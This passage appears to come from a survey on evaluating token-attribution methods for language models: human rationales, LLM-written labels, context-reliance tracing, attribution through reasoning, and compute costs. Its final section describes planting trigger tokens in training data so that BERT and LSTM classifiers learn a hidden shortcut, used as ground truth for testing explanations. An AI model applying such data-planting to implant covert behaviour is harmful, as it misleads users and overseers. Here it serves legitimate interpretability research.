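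Annotators may also know the correct answer before they start. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) uses two sets of rationales for sentences from film reviews. In one, about eight people per sentence first judged the opinion themselves, and the analysis kept only those who judged it correctly. In the other, two annotators with linguistic training saw the correct answer and marked the words that supported it. Knowing the answer prevents misreadings but encourages people to look for words that justify it. Both sets explain only correct answers, so they can't show which words led a model to make a mistake.

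### Merging several opinions into one

Most datasets combine their annotators' marks by majority vote. This removes accidental marks, but it can also remove valid evidence. If three annotators each choose a different sufficient word, no word has a majority, so the merged rationale is empty. Brandl and Eberle averaged the marks for the film sentences and applied a threshold of 0.5, so a word that three of eight people relied on does not count.

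Merging also affects the agreement figures reported for datasets. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with the majority vote of both and found an average F1 of 0.80. The annotators marked 99% of the words in the majority vote, but only 69% of the words they marked were in it. This is to be expected if the "majority" consists of the words both people marked. In that case, if both marked about the same number of words, the F1 between them would be about 0.69. The 0.80 is therefore not comparable with SCAT's 0.52, which is an average over pairs of translators.

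HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts labeled for hateful and offensive language, has three annotators per post and marked rationales averaging about nine words. People disagree about hate speech for reasons other than carelessness, and the results of Muscato and colleagues, described earlier, depend heavily on whether a word needs a mark from one annotator or from a majority. Climate-Fever, which contains claims about the climate and passages from Wikipedia, is difficult because the claims and passages can be unspecific. For example, the claim that "the polar bear population has been growing" names no place or period, and one of the passages mentions only bears. Brandl and Eberle instructed three annotators personally, but the annotators' average kappa for the marked tokens was only 0.36.

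### One task with seven instructions

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the choice of annotators. Chiang and Lee tested both on Mechanical Turk, using 100 film review sentences from the SST-2 dataset and 100 CoS-E questions, with three annotators for each.

Chiang and Lee first varied the workers' qualifications. Among workers with an approval rate above 80%, 17% of the CoS-E annotations had no words marked, although workers were warned in the instructions that such work would be rejected. With a minimum rate of 95%, this fell to 1.7%, but obviously bad annotations remained. Some workers marked only the first word, and others mainly punctuation and words like "the". Even some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification did this consistently, so Chiang and Lee selected reliable workers by hand for the rest of the study.

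These workers received one of seven instructions. Four were vague requests for "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added examples, with either short or long highlights. Under the last, more precise instruction, workers had to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer. On the film sentences, workers given this instruction marked 21% of the words, compared with 45% for those shown examples with long highlights. They also agreed with each other the most, while examples did not improve agreement.

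Chiang and Lee then used the different annotations to evaluate the same attribution scores from a BERT classifier. The table gives the average kappa for three of the instructions. All of the five methods except occlusion ignore the sign of a word's contribution.

| Method | Words that support the answer | Words whose removal lowers confidence | Examples with long highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
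| Integrated gradients | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| LIME | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients was the best method under the removal instruction but clearly worse than the other two gradient methods with long examples, even though neither the model nor the attribution scores had changed. Although occlusion also removes words, it improved only slightly under the removal instruction and stayed well behind the gradient methods.

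Most of the patterns found in the film sentences did not appear in the CoS-E questions. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions are shorter and people share more common sense than taste in films. The effect of instructions therefore varies between tasks, so researchers cannot apply a fixed correction. Such effects are also hard to check in most datasets. Chiang and Lee found that none of the seven *ERASER* datasets came with both detailed instructions and a description of the workers' qualifications.

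### Words that people overlook

Even careful annotators with good instructions can miss words that a model uses. Poerner and colleagues give an example from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups, where the task is to identify the group. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the collection, 11 of them in posts to an electronics group, so a classifier probably learns that it indicates electronics. The attribution method LRP marked "Kolstad" as relevant in one such post, but the human annotator did not.

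The annotator correctly identified what makes a post concern electronics, but LRP was probably right that the classifier relied on the name. A developer would want to know that the model uses this shortcut, yet the finding counts as an error when LRP's output is compared with the annotator's list. Poerner and colleagues therefore argue that attribution methods should reflect what the model attends to, even if people attend to something else.

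They nevertheless ran such a comparison, using an existing set of 188 posts about medicine and electronics, each with one hand-made list of relevant words. For each of five networks, they excluded the posts that the network classified wrongly, which left 137 to 150. The table gives each method's accuracy in the pointing game, with the listed words as evidence.

| Method | Four recurrent networks | Convolutional network |
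|---|---|---|
| LIME variant | 76–85% | 82% |
| LRP | 72–85% | 79% |
| DeepLIFT | 70–84% | 80% |
| Integrated gradients | 21–82% | 80% |
| Gradient times input | 14–80% | 79% |
| Deletion of one word | 33–80% | 65% |
| Occlusion (one word blanked) | 10–77% | 65% |
| Gradient norm | 7–31% | 74% |
| Random word | 6–9% | 8% |

LRP and DeepLIFT did well here, as they had in the agreement test. The LIME variant moved from the lower half to the top, probably because single words and short phrases are enough to identify a topic, so its inability to detect distant links didn't matter. Human marks can therefore separate good methods from bad ones, even though the marks are incomplete. But they are little help in ranking the leading methods, since a few names like "Kolstad" among 140 posts could reverse differences of two or three percentage points.

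Human rationales may also leave out text that affects the model less obviously. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) found that highly informative rationales were not likely to help models classify a text correctly, and that the surrounding text interfered with the information in the rationale. Training models to attend to rationales sometimes improved classification in a new domain, but the results varied across tasks and models.

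Researchers can also show people the words a method has selected, instead of asking them to mark words. *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) took 100 film reviews that a BERT model had classified and replaced everything except the 5 to 40 highest-scoring words with dots. Crowd workers guessed whether each review was positive or negative. With the five words chosen by integrated gradients, the majority of workers was right on 74% of the reviews, compared with 25% for random words and 30% for LIME. Over all lengths combined, LIME did slightly worse than random words.

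This design needs no marked ground truth and avoids disputes over how much to highlight, but it still rewards words that are informative to people. A method that picked out "terrible" and "wonderful" without consulting the model would do very well, while a faithful method that selected "Kolstad" would leave the workers unable to tell what the model answered.

### Labels written by language models

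Human marks are expensive, so some researchers now have language models produce them. *Learning to Explain*, from January 2026, needed marked examples to train a small network that predicts which words people would mark. HateXplain already had them, but SST-2 and CoLA, a dataset of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, did not. The study compared several models' marks with the human marks in HateXplain and chose Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It then tested seven prompts against 30 hand-marked examples for each of the other two datasets.

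The best prompt for SST-2 reached a micro-F1 (calculated over all words together) of 0.66. Its recall was 0.77 and its precision 0.58, so people had not marked 42% of the words the model selected. For CoLA, where a grammatical error often has a definite location, the micro-F1 was 0.88. Thirty examples is a small sample, and choosing the best of seven prompts tends to give a higher score than that prompt would get on new sentences.

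The test labels may also be unreliable. According to the main text, two people annotated the test sets independently, but according to the appendix, they verified rationales that the model had written. They agreed closely on SST-2, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). People who check the same suggestion are likely to agree more than people who start with an unmarked text, so this figure may partly measure how readily they accepted the model's choices. On CoLA, none of the 12 established attribution methods beat random marking, which had an F1 of 0.39. Either all the methods failed, or the labels and the fixed number of selected words made CoLA a poor test.

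In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (August 2026), Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues asked five large models to score how important each prompt sentence was to the generated text, and used those scores as the reference for attribution. They argue that large models are competent judges because these models share the built-in tendencies of the model under study. But models with similar tendencies could also make similar mistakes.

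The five models often disagreed. Rezaee and colleagues counted a match if one model's top sentence received the highest or second-highest score from another. For answers to open questions, pairs of models matched in 49% to 85% of cases. Gemma, Llama and Mistral agreed well with one another, as did Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, but agreement between the two groups was only 49% to 68%. The attribution method proposed in the paper matched the five models in 64% to 75% of cases, about as often as they matched one another, but its score could change considerably with a different choice of reference models.

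*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) offers some support for scoring whole sentences. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini an explanation of another model's answer and asked it to predict that model's answer to a new question about the same text. Naming the most important sentence raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most important word changed it by about one point at most. But a sentence contains more information than a word, so the result does not show that sentence scores are more faithful.

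Brandl and Eberle asked four open models to classify a text and, if the answer was correct, to extract the words that supported it. On English film sentences, the models' choices mostly agreed with the human rationales at a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6. Agreement was lower for some models in Danish and Italian, and it depended strongly on text length and task difficulty.

Attribution methods applied to the same models tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens instead. Annotators cannot mark these tokens because they see only the text, while the model also receives instructions and the markers that separate parts of the prompt. If such tokens do influence the answer, a faithful method will disagree with even a careful human rationale.

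## Generated text, long prompts and written reasoning

The tests so far each use a single prediction that a researcher chose in advance, such as "are" after "The pictures of the cat". A model's response to a real request may contain hundreds of tokens, so someone has to decide which of them need an explanation. Most words of a translated sentence, for example, would be the same whatever sentences came before it. The model's earlier output also becomes part of its input, so an attribution method may give its highest scores to the response rather than to the prompt.

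### Finding the words that depend on context

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) address the first problem in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* with a two-step method called PECoRe. It first finds the generated words that depend on the preceding sentences (the context), then traces each of them to particular context words.

In the first step, the model translates a sentence with the context available. PECoRe then removes the context, feeds the model the same translation one token at a time and records the new probability of each token. In one example, the model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" ("Are they at the hotel?") with the feminine pronoun "elles". Without the context "elles" becomes much less likely, while "hôtel" should hardly change. One way to measure the change at a token $y$ is the ratio

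$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{ctx}}(y) + P_{\text{no ctx}}(y)}$$

which is 0.5 if the context makes no difference. Another is the KL divergence between the two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary. PECoRe labels a token context-sensitive if its value is more than one standard deviation above the average for the sentence. This threshold is relative, so a sentence that hardly depends on its context can still yield context-sensitive tokens.

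The second step uses the word the model would produce without context as a foil. After "Sont-", that word is "ils", the masculine pronoun. PECoRe computes a gradient norm for every context word and keeps the words that stand out, again using a threshold of one standard deviation. It returns a list of pairs, such as "elles" and the feminine noun it refers to.

Sarti and colleagues tested two quantities for the gradient to explain, the difference between the two probabilities and the KL divergence. The first is less contrastive than it looks. The run without context contains no context words, so its probability cannot change with them, and for a context word $c$

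$$\nabla_c \big[P_{\text{ctx}}(y) - P_{\text{no ctx}}(y)\big] = \nabla_c P_{\text{ctx}}(y)$$

This is just the gradient of the target's probability. The KL version does use the comparison, because the probabilities from the run without context determine how much each vocabulary item counts.

To test the method, Sarti and colleagues needed labels for both the context-sensitive words and the context words that explain them. They started from the 1,000 test examples in SCAT, a dataset in which translators highlighted the words that decided a French pronoun. Many were unsuitable, either because software had mistaken the "it" in "hit" for a pronoun or because the deciding word was in the same sentence as the pronoun. The remaining 250 form SCAT+. The second test set is 400 translations from DiscEval-MT, a collection of handwritten examples in two parts. One part covers pronouns and the other ambiguous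 words. For example, the "bow" in "Hand me that bow" should be translated as "arc" after a sentence about shooting and as "ruban" after one about wrapping a present.

The three translation models had extra training on 242,000 examples with up to four preceding sentences, and then on about 11,000 examples from SCAT. This raised the share of SCAT+ pronouns that the best model translated correctly from 16% to 83%. (Some of these translations are correct even without context, which a later section takes up.)

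In the first step, the KL divergence and the probability ratios identified the labelled words well when the model needed the context to get them right, but the ratios did worse on the full test sets. The context's share of the total gradient was a poor guide, since a model can draw on the context for a word even when the context doesn't change which word it chooses.

Some of the apparent mistakes were correct. In one example, PECoRe picked out "votre", the formal word for "your", because the earlier French sentences also used the formal style. SCAT+ labels only pronouns whose gender is in question, so "votre" counted as an error.

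Sarti and colleagues ran the second step twice, first with the labelled context-sensitive words, as in single-word tests, and then with the words PECoRe itself had identified. Agreement with the human labels was lower in the second run. The drop was larger on SCAT+ and the DiscEval-MT pronouns, which resemble the models' training data, than on the ambiguous words. It was largest for the attention head with the best agreement on each dataset, which can only be chosen using the labels. The drop was smaller for the gradient methods, though their results varied widely between examples.

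Sarti and colleagues conclude that standard tests may overestimate plausibility on text similar to the training data. The drop probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because context words that correctly explain "votre" can also count as errors. But the second run is closer to real use, because a user with a new translation has no list of words to explain.

PECoRe also works on text without labels, where it can find mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Sarti and colleagues applied it to translations of Wikipedia passages. In one, a model referred to the King and Madam Elizabeth as "elles", although French uses "ils" for a mixed group, and PECoRe traced the pronoun to the "mob of market women" in the previous sentence. In another, a model turned the score 26-00 into "26:00", and PECoRe pointed to the time "10:00" earlier in the text. A dataset built around grammar rules or pronouns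 would not have included the second mistake. These explanations are convincing, but Sarti and colleagues selected them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often PECoRe is right.

### When the model's own words count as input

PECoRe scores only the context. Most attribution software scores everything the model has read, including the response so far. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that the scores then have no fixed meaning until one specifies the question they answer. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black." as "Le chien est noir." There are at least three reasonable ways to explain the result:

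| Output to explain | Tokens that can receive scores | Tokens held fixed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "noir" | Prompt and "Le chien est" | None | What helped the model predict "noir"? |
| "noir" | Prompt | "Le chien est" | Given the French so far, which prompt words led to "noir"? |
| The whole French sentence | Prompt | The French sentence | Which prompt words led to this translation? |

For the first question, high scores on "Le chien est" are correct, because an adjective is likely to follow these words. For the second, the answer should be "black". Nguyen calls the full set of choices an Attribution Contract. It covers the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, the way the model generates text, and the tokens eligible for attribution.

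Holding a token fixed means the model still receives it but the method does not vary it. In integrated gradients, a token is held fixed if it has the same embedding in the baseline as in the input. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero, so the token's score is also zero.

Nguyen measured how much the choice matters on 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public set of short factual questions. The model was OLMoE-1B-7B, which wrote answers of up to 16 tokens, and the method was integrated gradients. With all tokens eligible, the absolute scores divided as follows:

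| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template (markers that separate parts of the prompt) | 36% |
| The model's own answer so far | 29% |
| The user's question | 25% |
| System prompt (general instructions) | 10% |

Much of the template's share fell on the marker that opens every input, which tends to attract attention without carrying content. The model's own words received a slightly larger share than the question. When Nguyen held the answer fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the first, and only a little over half of the top five tokens stayed the same. These figures come from one method and very short answers, so the shares may be quite different in a long response.

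Attribution scores show only which tokens helped the model predict the next one. Suppose a model adds a false fact to a summary, and the scores for that fact fall mostly on the preceding words of the summary. A developer who concludes that the source document had no influence, and so tries to change how the model generates text, commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. To find out whether a passage in the document prompted the error, the developer should hold the summary fixed and score only the document.

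Holding the earlier output words fixed also has a drawback, because it ignores the prompt's influence on those words. The model writes "noir" rather than the feminine "noire" because "chien" is masculine, and it wrote "chien" because the prompt contains "dog". If "Le chien est" is fixed, "dog" gets no credit for the masculine form.

The choice of score also changes the ranking. Nguyen explained the same token using its logit, its log-probability and its probability, and the rank correlations between the results were only 0.47 to 0.62. Unlike the logit, the log-probability also depends on the scores of competing tokens. Contrastive attribution removes the choice between logit and log-probability, because the difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

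A diffusion language model starts from a sequence of blanks or noise and fills it in over many steps, rather than writing from left to right. If it answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, one can ask which prompt words led to the answer, and also which step committed the model to "Paris" instead of another city. Deleting tokens cannot identify that step, so Nguyen proposes altering the step and running the rest of the process again.

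Nguyen argues that a test should change only the eligible tokens and then recompute the score being explained. For a written answer, this means measuring how probable the original answer remains after the prompt changes, because having the model write a new answer would test something else.

### Evidence placed in one passage

Researchers can get ground truth for generated answers by putting the answer to a question in one passage and surrounding it with irrelevant material. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* does this with 2,000 pairs of passages, each consisting of part of a story summary followed by a science text that contains the answer to the question that comes next. In one item, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, and the next sentence explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in a plant's leaves. The question is where photosynthesis takes place, and the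 attribution method has to explain the first token of the model's answer.

The score for each item is called Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA). If $E$ is the set of evidence tokens in the science passage, $N$ is the set of all tokens in the story passage, and the scores over both passages sum to 1, then

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{i \in E} \phi_i - \sum_{j \in N} \phi_j$$

A method without negative scores can reach at most 1, by putting all of its attribution on the evidence. Chance level is well below 0. With two passages of 20 tokens each and three evidence tokens, equal scores for all tokens give $3/40 - 20/40 = -0.43$. The paper reports values between −0.28 and −0.41 for integrated gradients and takes negative values as a sign that a method cannot isolate the right tokens, but they could equally mean that the method does about as well as chance.

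The size of HETA's lead over other methods is unclear because its reported DSA scores, the paper's best results, can't follow the stated definition. HETA never gives negative scores, so its DSA can be at most 1 under that definition, but the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 each marked the tokens needed for the answer, and the tokens marked by both were used as the evidence. On 200 items that two experts labelled by hand, 93% of these shared tokens were correct, and they included 88% of the tokens the experts had chosen. Mislabelled tokens are therefore a small problem compared with problems in the test's design.

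The science passage always comes second, directly before the question, so a method that favours recent text has an advantage. The passages also differ in topic, so a rule that picks the passage sharing words with the question, such as "photosynthesis" and "plant", would be right every time without using the model. Putting the passages in random order and choosing two on the same topic would make the test harder to pass by accident.

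The more basic difficulty is that the model may not use the evidence placed in a passage. Many language models have learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves. If a model relies on this training instead of the passage, a faithful method may give the passage a low score, which the test would count as a failure. Running the model without the passage, as in PECoRe's first step, would help identify these items. If "leaves" is just as likely without the passage, the passage is doubtful as ground truth.

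Even that check has limits. A model may copy the word from the passage even if it could answer from memory. Erasing the passage might then have no effect, because the model would answer from memory instead. The irrelevant passage is also an imperfect control, because it could affect the prediction without containing the answer, for example by making a word from the story more likely. A method that correctly reports this influence would lose points.

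### Explaining failures on real benchmarks

Researchers know where the evidence is in a constructed passage, but users want explanations mainly when a model fails on an ordinary task. Tan and colleagues applied contrastive attribution to small open models' failures on four standard benchmarks. They mostly used Qwen3-0.6B, with Qwen3-4B for the agent tasks. A clean case is a failure with one identifiable wrong token and one suitable foil.

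| Benchmark | Task | Average input, in tokens | Failures | Clean cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 54 | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks for AI agents | 12,374 | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 116 | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 169 | 270 | 19.6% |

Four large language models each proposed the earliest token at which the response went wrong. If at least two agreed, a person checked the proposal. On the three benchmarks with short prompts, two or more models chose exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, and tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%. The looser standard is lenient here, because a token three places away is a different prediction with different causes.

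The foil had to be a token that would have led to a correct response. Tan and colleagues tried the model's ten most likely alternatives at the point of failure and took the highest-ranked one that did so. If none did, they turned to suggestions from a larger model in the same family, and finally to their own judgement. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the foil's by more than 1, so that rounding errors could not account for the preference.

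Most failures did not meet these conditions. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of all failures were excluded because no foil could fix the response. On EvalPlus, the largest group (43%) was excluded because it was unclear which token was wrong. The clean cases are therefore failures caused by a single choice. Errors that build up over several steps, or that reflect an ability the model lacks, are mostly missing. The number of clean cases is also uncertain. The percentages imply about 145 for the three benchmarks with short prompts, but an appendix gives the total as 57.

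Changing the foil had a limited effect on the attributions. Tan and colleagues tried three other foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same.

For each clean case, they computed AttnLRP scores, and two annotators judged whether the scores showed why the model had chosen the wrong token. The annotators decided that they did in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. The most common pattern was a low score for a token that should have mattered, like the instruction not to use commas in the earlier example. High scores for irrelevant tokens were also frequent, particularly in code and agent tasks.

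In one coding example, the task was to list the even digits between two numbers, `a` and `b`, in ascending order. Since `a` may be the larger number, the loop has to start from the smaller one, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote "range(a" instead of "range(min". AttnLRP gave a high score to the "(a" in the first line of the function, which suggests that the model was repeating a familiar piece of the text. The same token scored much lower for the larger Qwen3-8B.

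Input scores were less helpful in other cases. One prompt told the model to repeat a request and then suggest names in double angular brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of the opening bracket. "First" in the instructions had a high score in favour of the error, but the bracket symbol and the word "brackets" had strong scores against it, so the scores alone did not explain the model's clear preference for "First". Tan and colleagues then followed the scores layer by layer. Support for the bracket rose sharply at layer 16, and support for "First" overtook it in later layers. This shows where in the network the wrong choice prevailed, but does not explain why.

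This second analysis still left a substantial share of the failures on MATH unexplained. In one case, a model had written 1.4 as the start of the value of $(1.0175)^{20}$ and predicted "0" as the next digit instead of the correct "1". The prompt contains all the relevant numbers, and no input token explains the error better than the others. The error is in the calculation, which scores for individual input tokens cannot show.

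These judgements have no independent ground truth. An annotator who sees a low score for "commas" concludes that the model gave the word too little weight, but the attribution method may have missed the word's influence. On EvalPlus, the two annotators initially agreed on whether the scores explained a failure in only 47% of cases. Agreement rose to 88% after they discussed the definitions of the categories.

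Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes on the IFEval failures. In larger models, which mostly avoided the errors, the scores for the instructions shifted from favouring the wrong token to opposing it. They interpret this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. Part of the shift is arithmetic, though, because the scores as a whole fall with the logit difference, as in Ferrando and colleagues' comparison of correct and wrong predictions. It is more informative that the shift included the words that stated the constraint.

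### Following influence through written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the answer may depend on the prompt mainly through those steps. The usual way to explain such an answer is to take the scores for each output token, discard those that fall on generated text and add up the rest. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* argues that this loses most of the path from the prompt to the answer, and proposes a method called CAGE that passes the discarded scores back to the prompt.

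Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "Anna has 3 apples" and "Ben has twice as many", and asks for the total. The model writes "Ben has 6" and then "Together they have 9". CAGE can use any attribution method to score each generated sentence against everything before it. It replaces negative scores with 0 and divides the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated sentence add up to 1. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented, and the question itself is left out):

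| Generated sentence | "Anna has 3 apples" | "Ben has twice as many" | "Ben has 6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ben has 6" | 0.4 | 0.6 | – |
| "Together they have 9" | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |

The usual method would report 0.3 for Anna's sentence and 0 for Ben's, as if the second had nothing to do with the total. CAGE divides the 0.7 for "Ben has 6" between the sentences that led to it. Anna's sentence gets $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, and Ben's gets $0 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. For longer reasoning, let $A$ be the square matrix of all these scores, with rows of zeros for the prompt. The total influence along paths of every length is

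$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The sum is finite because influence only runs forwards in the text. The same calculation would give "dog" credit for its effect on "noir" through "chien".

The researchers tested CAGE with five base methods on two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The three datasets required the models to combine several pieces of information or to write out their reasoning. The researchers measured whether the attribution scores covered prompt sentences known to be needed, and whether the scores reflected the model's behaviour. CAGE improved the results by up to 40% on average and by up to 134% in the best case. These gains are relative, so a large percentage gain may start from a low score.

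In one example, an output sentence drew on the third and fifth sentences of the prompt. The usual method and CAGE both credited these, but only CAGE also credited the second. The paper takes this as a sign that the model kept track of facts it had already used, to avoid repeating them. That is plausible, but CAGE also passes on any credit given to earlier output sentences. If the base method overestimated how much this output sentence depended on an earlier one, the second prompt sentence would receive some credit too.

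CAGE replaces negative scores with 0 because, according to its paper, they change sign and cancel out when multiplied along a path. This can remove useful information. In the failures Tan and colleagues studied, the most useful clue was often a negative score, such as that of an instruction that counted against the wrong token but too weakly. CAGE also makes each row sum to 1, which hides how strong the influences were. Raw scores of 0.01 and 0.03 become 0.25 and 0.75, just as raw scores of 1 and 3 do. A sentence that the model would have written regardless of the prompt therefore still appears to come entirely from the text before it.

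Written reasoning can also change which token needs explaining. Tan and colleagues switched it off on every benchmark except GAIA2 to keep the responses simple. When they turned it back on for 21 IFEval failures, the annotations stayed the same in 16, the wrong token or foil changed in four, and the model never stopped writing in one.

### The cost of scoring long inputs

The compute needed for an explanation depends on both the length of the prompt and the number of output tokens to explain. Erasing tokens one at a time from a GAIA2 prompt of average length takes 12,374 extra runs of the model. If the response is fixed, each run gives the probabilities of all the response tokens, so a longer response needs no additional runs. Gradient methods score the whole prompt in one backward pass, but each output token needs its own pass unless the researcher explains the tokens' summed log-probability.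 Integrated gradients multiplies the number of passes by the number of steps, so explaining 200 output tokens separately at 100 steps each takes 20,000 passes. CAGE needs scores for every generated unit, so it uses sentences rather than tokens as units.

Using more steps does not always make integrated gradients accurate. The scores should add up to the change in the model's output, a property called completeness. Nguyen measured how far they were from doing so on 60 questions with OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The median gap was 56% of the output change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. The selection of subnetworks changes abruptly as the input moves from the baseline to the real text, and the gradient does not capture these jumps. When Nguyen kept the selection fixed, the gap at 200 steps fell to 17%.

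Following scores through the layers takes more computation than AttnLRP's single backward pass for the input, because finding the links between two layers takes one pass per token. Tan and colleagues reduce the time by processing several tokens at once. For 1,508 tokens on Qwen3-0.6B, batches of eight cut it from 6.2 to 2.7 seconds, but batches of 16 were slower than batches of eight. The time still rises steeply with input length. On Qwen3-8B, making the input six times as long increased the time about 42-fold, from 0.32 to 13.3 seconds.

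*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds second derivatives, which show how the gradient itself changes. Its score is

$$\phi_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

where $M_i$ follows attention from token $i$ to the prediction, $S_i$ measures the second derivatives, $I_i$ is the KL divergence caused by masking the token, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. For 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds on a model with 6 billion parameters. An approximation that simplifies the second derivatives and divides the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens took 580 seconds, with a slightly lower faithfulness score (0.55 instead of 0.58). The paper acknowledges that windows may miss links between distant parts of a text. In a prompt of 12,000 tokens, those could include the link between an instruction at the beginning and the error it should have prevented.

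## Planting the correct answer in the data

People who label evidence cannot see what a model relies on, so their labels may differ from the tokens that a faithful attribution method identifies. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data, confirming that the model has learned to depend on it, and then testing whether attribution methods find it. The HETA test with paired passages did not include this confirmation step.

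In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show why developers need such a test. They applied four attribution methods to BERT's classification of one film review. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score of any token, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in the reviews could not confirm or rule this out from these scores.

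### Teaching a model a known shortcut

Bastings and colleagues start with an ordinary set of labelled texts and choose a rule to plant. The rules use special tokens that never occur in the original texts, so nothing in the data contradicts them:

| Shortcut | Rule |
|---|---|
| Single token | "#0" means label 0, and "#1" means label 1 |
| Token in context | "#0" or "#1" decides the label, but only if a third special token is also present |
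| Ordered pair | "#0" before "#1" means label 0, and "#1" before "#0" means label 1 |

The two-token rules imitate a real shortcut. BERT classifiers trained on film reviews largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", although a "3" alone does not indicate a bad review.

To plant the ordered pair, the researchers copy a random review, insert "#0" and "#1" in random order at random positions, and change the label to the one the rule requires. The rest of the review then carries no information about the label. These copies make the dataset 20% larger. To encourage the model to learn that one token doesn't determine the label, the researchers also add single special tokens to some of the original reviews without changing their labels.

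They then train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original, and test both on new texts that all contain the shortcut. Models trained with the shortcut were right at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained without it. The other words in these texts were therefore no help, so the models trained with the shortcut must have used the special tokens. Planting a shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models had also learned the original task.

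These checks are weaker for the rules with two tokens. Every text in the synthetic test set contains both, so a model could reach perfect accuracy using only "#0" or "#1", without the context token. The single tokens in the original reviews discourage this during training, but the accuracy figures do not show whether they prevent it. If a model does use only one token, a method that highlights only that token could be correct.

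The last step is to rank the tokens of each text by attribution score and compute the precision of the top $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted tokens. A method's result is the mean of these precisions over all texts. Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking one must go to find every planted token.

### How often the methods found the planted tokens

The experiments used an LSTM and BERT on three datasets: short sentences from film reviews (SST-2), film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the precision on SST-2. A random ranking would score about 0.05 for a single token and 0.1 for two.

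| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
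| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT. Its lowest precision across all three datasets was 0.87, for the token-in-context rule in long reviews. On the LSTM it scored about 0.5 for the two-token rules, which is what it would score by finding one token and missing the other, and only 0.37 for the single-token rule in toxicity comments. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which let information bypass each layer.

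The gradient norm also did well on BERT-base in the agreement tests, but poorly on recurrent networks and Llama-3.2-1B. Its success on planted tokens is therefore good evidence for using it on BERT, but only weak evidence for using it on other models.

The norm, the mean and gradient times input all start from the same gradient and differ only in how they turn it into one score per token. On BERT, this choice changed the precision for a single planted token from 0.99 to 0.41 or 0.29. Taking the mean works badly because positive and negative components cancel out. Another team had reported that attribution methods found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that team's use of the mean. Readers could easily have concluded from that result that gradients cannot find shortcuts in BERT.

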